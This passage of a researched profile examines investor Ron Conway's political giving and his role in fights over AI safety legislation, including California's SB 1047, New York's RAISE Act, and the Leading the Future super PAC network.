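Newsom was mayor of San Francisco from 2004 to 2011. The Jobs with Justice report found that Lee later collected $427,625 from the technology industry as mayor, ten times as much as Newsom had, according to Gonzales. The clearest evidence that Conway supported Newsom dates from Newsom's years as governor.

When opponents tried to recall Governor Newsom in 2021, Conway organized an open letter in his defense with 74 other technology and business leaders. Axios' *Silicon Valley leaders push back on governor recall efforts* (2021) lists Laurene Powell Jobs and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt among the signatories. Conway said replacing Newsom with "a Trump Republican" would reverse the state's progress against Covid, according to Fox Business' *Silicon Valley leaders oppose 'politically motivated' Newsom recall in letter*.

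He also gave $200,000 to the campaign against Newsom's recall. The Los Angeles Times' *These tech investors are spending big on either side of California recall* (2021) lists a gift 15 times as large from the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, so the list of names Conway assembled was a more unusual contribution than his money. Newsom survived the vote. Conway does not oppose recalls in general. The Oaklandside (2024) named him as a major funder of the campaign to recall Oakland's mayor, Sheng Thao, also a Democrat.

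In June 2025 Conway gave $100,000 to Newsom's Campaign for Democracy Committee, a joint fundraising committee that divides large checks among several political committees. Capitol Weekly ranked Conway 80th among California's most influential unelected political figures that year and wrote that Newsom listens to him "on all things tech." It added that his effect on pending bills was unknown.

Newsom has other reasons to favor the industry. CalMatters' *Gavin Newsom walks a fine line on tech’s Trump ties* points out that the state budget depends heavily on technology wealth and that a presidential campaign would need donors. This makes it hard to tell how much influence Conway had on any one decision, including the governor's 2024 veto of the AI safety bill SB 1047.

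### Federal giving and national causes

Conway's national political giving has favored Democrats for years. He reportedly spent more than $1 million on the party's 2018 campaign to win the House. He gave $250,000 to Unite the Country, a super PAC supporting Joe Biden, according to the Revolving Door Project. He also gave about $500,000 to two funds connected with Kamala Harris, according to *Tech billionaire Ron Conway blindsided by crypto allies* (Gerut, 2024).

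His largest federal gifts in 2025 appear below, from filings that Follow the Crypto, a website tracking political money, has compiled.

| Recipient | When in 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| House Majority PAC, the House Democrats' super PAC | March to November | $2,013,235 |
| Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee, the party's House committee | January | $578,200 |
| Digidems PAC, which connects technology workers with Democratic campaigns | December | $150,000 |
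| Campaign for Democracy Committee (Newsom) | June | $100,000 |
| Jeffries Battleground Protection Fund, for Democrats in competitive districts | September | $91,000 |
| Resolute Courage PAC, which has supported Representative Zoe Lofgren | August | $50,000 |

All the entries for 2025 add up to about $3.2 million, and four-fifths of that went to the two House committees. The total probably counts some money twice. The list shows a gift of about $3,231 to each of sixteen House candidates on September 30, the same day as the $91,000 gift to the Jeffries fund, which may have passed the money on to them. The list includes no Republican candidates or Republican party committees. It ends in December 2025, so it leaves out his giving in the midterm year.

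Conway has also campaigned for gun safety and changes to immigration law. Through his Smart Tech Challenges Foundation, he put $1 million into a 2013 competition to develop safer firearms. He also joined the advisory board of Sandy Hook Promise, which parents of children killed in the 2012 school shooting helped found. In 2013 he backed FWD.us, a technology industry group that lobbies for immigration reform.

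### Fairshake and the Salesforce Foundation

Conway's loyalty to the Democrats is recent enough to be open to question. In December 2014 he publicly criticized Democratic Senator Dianne Feinstein's report on CIA torture, and four months later he attended a fundraiser for the Republican Jeb Bush, entering through the hotel's underground garage. Since then he has twice broken with business allies over politics.

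In December 2023 Conway gave $500,000 to Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry, according to The Block's *Key Democratic patron Ron Conway departs from top crypto super PAC Fairshake* (2024). In August 2024 Fairshake's network said it would spend $12 million to help the Republican challenger to Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of cryptocurrency who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Conway had invested in at least ten crypto companies, so Brown's defeat might have helped him financially.

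He left anyway, with an angry email to Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and other industry leaders. Gizmodo's *Billionaire Pulls Support From Major Crypto PAC* quotes his complaint that the movement had "a moderate faction and a Donald Trump faction." But much of the email concerned his own standing. Conway was due to meet Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democrats' leader, the next day to discuss a crypto bill, and nobody had warned him about the Ohio campaign. He called it a "slap in the face" to both of them. Party loyalty and a wish to protect his access both led him to leave, so the episode doesn't show which mattered more.

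Conway's break with the people involved was short. Moore (2025) noted in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* that a year later he was helping to fund Leading the Future, an AI industry group that Andreessen and Horowitz's firm had helped launch. Josh Vlasto, one of the group's two leaders, had been a Fairshake spokesman.

Conway had less to gain from his second break, with Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce. In October 2025 Benioff said he supported President Trump and wanted the National Guard in San Francisco. Conway had been his friend for more than 25 years and a director of the Salesforce Foundation, the company's education charity, for a decade. He argued with Benioff privately for several days, then resigned from the foundation's board.

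In his resignation, Conway wrote of Marc Benioff, "I now barely recognize the person I have so long admired" (Smith, 2025, *Ron Conway skewers Marc Benioff in board resignation after 25 years*). He also objected to immigration raids on families without criminal records, and accused Benioff of wanting troops because Benioff disliked paying for security at the company's annual conference. Salesforce replied that it was grateful for Conway's work. Conway gave up a charity post and strained an old friendship by resigning, which makes the resignation better evidence of conviction than the Fairshake email, though his position was also popular in San Francisco.

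Benioff later walked back his remarks. According to CalMatters, Trump said he had dropped his plans for the city after talking with Benioff and Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang. Conway's resignation added to the pressure on Benioff, whom other San Francisco leaders had already condemned.

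## Opposition to state AI bills and money for an AI super PAC

Conway has said little in public about how governments should regulate AI. He has signed two letters, and he promised to help write an alternative after Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024. Most other claims about his views come from allies, critics and campaign finance filings.

### The 2024 open letter

In March 2024 Conway's firm, SV Angel, published an open letter titled *Build AI for a Better Future*. It compares AI to the printing press and electricity, and says people have a "collective responsibility" to maximize its benefits and mitigate its risks. Conway wrote on X that SV Angel was "proud to initiate" the letter, according to Finextra. Sam Altman said he was "excited for the spirit of this letter," Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft signed it, as did several companies in which SV Angel has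 reportedly invested, including Mistral and Hugging Face.

VentureBeat complained that the letter was short on "specificity and context." The letter is nearly useless as a guide to Conway's policy views. It doesn't mention a bill or call for any rule, so both supporters and opponents of AI regulation could sign it.

### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat whom Conway had supported, wrote the California AI safety bill SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons, and to write safety plans. It covered only developers that spent more than $100 million training a model, which was more than the estimated cost of any known model in August 2024, according to The American Prospect.

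The bill would have enforced these duties through liability. Jacobin's *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) explains that a company could owe damages and penalties if its model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage and its safeguards fell short of industry best practice or government standards. The state attorney general could also sue over an imminent threat to public safety. The bill would also have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*.

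OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Andreessen Horowitz led the public campaign against it. Eight California Democrats in Congress urged Newsom to veto it, and Nancy Pelosi came out against it the next day. *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) lists Conway among the wealthy investors who fought it. Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the bill. Anthropic did so more cautiously, writing that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs."

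Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that regulating only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. Opponents had mostly made the opposite complaint, that the bill would burden too many developers. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which drew on anonymous supporters of the bill, doubted that anyone on either side held Newsom's stated view. His message therefore does not show what Conway may have told him.

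After the veto, Conway pledged to work with Newsom on a "responsible and safe AI regulatory framework." He doesn't seem to have explained in public what he thought was wrong with SB 1047. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, said he didn't understand Conway's opposition, noting that Conway had no more AI investments than many other people and showed some signs of believing in innovation for its own sake.

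*Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an opinion article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, makes a much more serious allegation. It says Conway was reported to have pressed hard for the bill's defeat, "seemingly threatening to ruin Wiener's career." The article doesn't quote the threat or say who heard it, and it includes no reply from Conway. Astral Codex Ten's sources had good reason to pass on such a story, but the blog says only that Conway "apparently lobbied against the bill."

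Wiener's political career survived. In October 2026, while he was running for Congress, Public First, a political network that supports AI regulation, gave another $3 million to a super PAC backing him, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

Conway could have pressured politicians without threatening anyone. Catie Stewart, a consultant who used to work for Wiener, said after the veto that it was "just hard" to go up against "people like a Ron Conway," especially for a governor who might run for president and need donors. But Newsom had also heard from Pelosi, OpenAI and Google, any of whom could have had the same effect.

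In 2025 Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents. Capitol Weekly had expected Conway's influence to be important if the bill reached Newsom. Either Conway did not ask for a veto or Newsom refused.

### The investors' letter on the RAISE Act

The next dispute was over New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote to regulate frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. On May 29, 2025, Ron and Topher Conway joined 28 other people and one firm, mostly New York venture investors, in a letter asking legislative leaders to reconsider the bill. Empire Report's *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation* (2025) published the text. The letter is the most detailed argument about AI policy that carries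 Conway's name, though he was one of many signatories and may not have written any of it.

The investors' best argument was about audits. According to the letter, the bill required an outside audit every year, and there were too few qualified auditors to do this without delaying new models. A shortage was plausible because the field was new, but few companies spent enough to need an audit, and a yearly audit would not have to delay each release. Lawmakers seem to have dropped the requirement before passing the bill that June. Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* describes yearly reviews of safety plans in the passed version and mentions no outside audits.

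The letter also claimed that the bill would favor "established, large corporations over nimble, growing startups." The bill as passed applied to developers that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing power for training. A startup that raised $5 million in its seed round would have had to spend 20 times that amount before the bill covered it, so nearly all of SV Angel's seed-stage companies would have been exempt. The objection is stronger for a young company that has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to train models but has few customers. Such a company would have had the same duties as Google and much less revenue to pay for them.

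The investors also warned that individuals and small teams would face "prohibitive legal and financial risks" if they released open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. The threshold weakens this warning, because very few individuals have $100 million to spend on training. A stronger argument, which the letter doesn't make, is that a company like Meta might stop releasing large open models to avoid liability for what others do with them, which would hurt small developers who build on those models. The bill also had provisions on knowledge distillation, which means using a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities. Lawmakers were targeting companies such as China's DeepSeek, but the provisions gave developers of cheaper models some reason to worry.

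Finally, the letter predicted that AI companies would take their investment to other states and countries. It said that New York City had over 2,000 AI startups and that the city's AI companies had raised more than $27 billion since 2019, but it named no company that planned to leave. Moving would have done little to help a developer avoid the bill, which was meant to cover even companies based elsewhere, such as DeepSeek.

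### Governor Hochul's rewrite

Governor Kathy Hochul went months without acting on the bill and raised money from both sides in the meantime. Conway and the industry association Tech:NYC each held a fundraiser for her, according to Dayen, the executive editor of The American Prospect. Lapowsky reported that Bores held one that brought in $250,000. Some of Dayen's sources suspected that Hochul was delaying to collect as much as possible from each side.

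In December 2025 she proposed replacing the entire bill with text close to California's SB 53. The table compares the two versions, using details from Lapowsky and Dayen.

| Provision | Bill as passed | Hochul's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | More than $100 million spent on training compute | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Models with an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | Release banned | No ban |
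| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, unless someone is in imminent danger of death |
| What developers must report | Evidence of increased risk | Harm that has already happened |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million |
| Distilled models | Covered | Not covered |

For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum fine for a first violation would have fallen from 2% of that revenue to 0.2%. The new threshold would also have exempted well-funded young developers with few customers, the only kind of startup with a good case against the original bill. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* likewise reported that the changes removed the ban on releasing dangerous models.

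Hochul's spokesperson told Lapowsky that "Campaign donations have no impact on government decisions." The timing of Conway's fundraiser can't prove otherwise. Money alone didn't decide the matter, since Hochul tried to replace Bores's bill even though he had raised a quarter of a million dollars for her.

Hochul had other reasons to weaken the bill. President Trump was about to sign an order against state AI laws, and AI companies had been asking her to follow the California model. One of Lapowsky's sources had a "gut reaction" that a super PAC had scared her, because ads attacking Bores had started that week. Lapowsky's sources also said the rewrite went further than Tech:NYC had wanted, which makes it less likely that the proposal was simply a favor to the industry's local lobby.

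Hochul signed the act later that month after negotiating with the legislature. The final version restored the 72-hour deadline and set fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but it kept her revenue threshold. On most points it was closer to her proposal than to the bill lawmakers had passed.

### Leading the Future and the campaign against Bores

The attack advertisements came from Leading the Future, a network of political committees that AI investors and executives launched in August 2025 to oppose strict AI regulation. The network planned to support friendly candidates in both parties and oppose those it saw as holding back the industry. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) names Conway as one of its supporters.

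It also wants a single "national regulatory framework for AI," which NOTUS (2026) calls a euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws. This is usually called federal preemption, when a national law or rule overrides state laws on the same subject. Neither of Conway's letters mentions preemption. His support for the network suggests he was at least willing to help a campaign for it, but donors to political groups don't always agree with every aim.

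Conway's disclosed gift was small for someone the network named among the main donors to Leading the Future. Filings show that he gave $500,000 to Think Big, the network's super PAC for Democratic races, between October 15 and December 31, 2025. Transformer's *Leading the Future* (2026) lists the parent committee's top donors up to March 2026. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each, and the AI company Perplexity gave $100,000. Conway is not on the list, so he gave the parent committee no more than Perplexity did in that period. He could also have given to the network's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which doesn't have to disclose its donors.

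By October 14, 2026, Think Big had raised $25.03 million, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026). The parent committee supplied $24.5 million (about 98%), and Conway's gift made up about 2%. He had given four times as much to House Majority PAC in 2025.

The 2% figure understates how much Conway's money may have helped at the start. Think Big released its first advertisement against Bores in the second week of December 2025, but the parent committee's first transfer, of $5 million, is dated December 15. Conway was the only other large donor that year. If his gift had arrived by the time the advertisement came out, it was nearly all the money Think Big had. If it hadn't, the committee must have been running on credit. By the end of the year, Think Big had spent only a little over $100,000.

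Think Big later spent $8.16 million against Bores, who was running in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. That was 43% of its independent expenditures up to December 1, 2026. The rest supported other Democrats, including $1.43 million for Jesse Jackson Jr. If every donor's money were spread evenly over Think Big's spending, Conway's share of the campaign against Bores would be about $163,000.

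Bores lost the primary in June 2026 to Micah Lasher. It is hard to credit the advertisements with his defeat, because his supporters spent more. Leading the Future and Public First together spent $21.3 million on the race for or against Bores (Sledge 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*), which implies that about $13 million went to helping him. The result was also poor for opponents of regulation, because Lasher has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that co-sponsored SB 1047, is quoted in Encode's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* as saying that the network went into the race as "a genuinely frightening force" and came out much less imposing. Calvin opposes the network, but its behavior afterwards fits his description.

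Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that Brockman told OpenAI's staff he had no plans to give a second $25 million and called the matter "so much of a distraction." The network spent modestly before the November general election, mostly in safe seats. Sledge calculated that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races. Wins by the network's candidates in safe seats would therefore be weak evidence of its power.

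### Jay Carney and Conway's reported regret

In September 2026 SV Angel hired Jay Carney, who was President Obama's press secretary and later ran corporate affairs at Amazon. *Elites Influencing Democrats on AI Policy* (Clarke, 2026) lists him as general partner and head of policy and communications. Carney's main task is Project Blueprint, an initiative to shape national AI policy and repair relations between the industry and Democrats who want new rules. Conway had donated heavily to Kamala Harris's campaign, and she called the project an "encouraging effort."

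Legum and Crosby (2026) were much less impressed in *Corporate mercenary is a bipartisan profession*, citing a 2021 Reuters investigation of internal Amazon documents, which credited Carney's team with killing or weakening privacy bills in more than 20 states. In Washington state, Amazon and other companies persuaded lawmakers to insert the lobbyists' wording into a bill on voice recordings and face scans. Carney's record is a reason to read Project Blueprint's proposals closely, though it isn't enough to predict what they will contain.

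Hashim and Irwin reported that, a month after the appointment, Carney was quoted as saying Conway regretted ever giving money to Leading the Future. Think Big's filings up to mid-October show no second gift from him. His reason for regretting the gift is less clear. Hashim thinks the network repeated Fairshake's mistake of attracting donors from both parties and then alienating them with partisan moves. If so, Conway objected to his political associates, as he had when he left Fairshake, and may still dislike state AI laws as much as before. By October the network was also unpopular and short of new money, so he risked little by expressing regret.

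### Financial interest and conviction

Conway's critics say he opposes AI rules because he owns shares in AI companies. Transformer's article on the veto mentions his stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral just before describing his lobbying against SB 1047. He does have a financial interest, since multimillion-dollar fines and liability for disasters could make such companies less valuable. He was open about it in New York, where the letter's signatories introduced themselves as investors in the city's startups.

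Conway's reported stake in Anthropic complicates the charge, because the company funds the other side of the argument and a wish to please the companies he invests in would not by itself determine which side he took. Anthropic gave SB 1047 qualified support and has since given millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on condition that the money not be used for elections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million of his own money. Most of Conway's other startups are too small for either state's bill to have covered them.

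Conway's record before AI suggests that he opposes new burdens on startups in general. In San Francisco, he campaigned for lower taxes on young technology companies and against limits on Airbnb. These positions have also been profitable for him, so his record doesn't show whether he acts from belief or self-interest. It would be easier to argue that he opposed the New York bill on its merits if the letter had described it more carefully. The $100 million threshold was the easiest part of the bill to check, but the letter's warnings about small teams and startups mostly left it out.

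The industry's position had shifted by September 2026, when Amodei called for federal regulation of all American frontier developers and Altman and Musk endorsed the idea. SV Angel announced Project Blueprint the same month. Conway may have changed his mind for the same reasons they did, or he may have followed the companies he invests in. If Carney's team made a proposal that those companies opposed, it would be the first good evidence that Conway's views on AI policy are independent of theirs.
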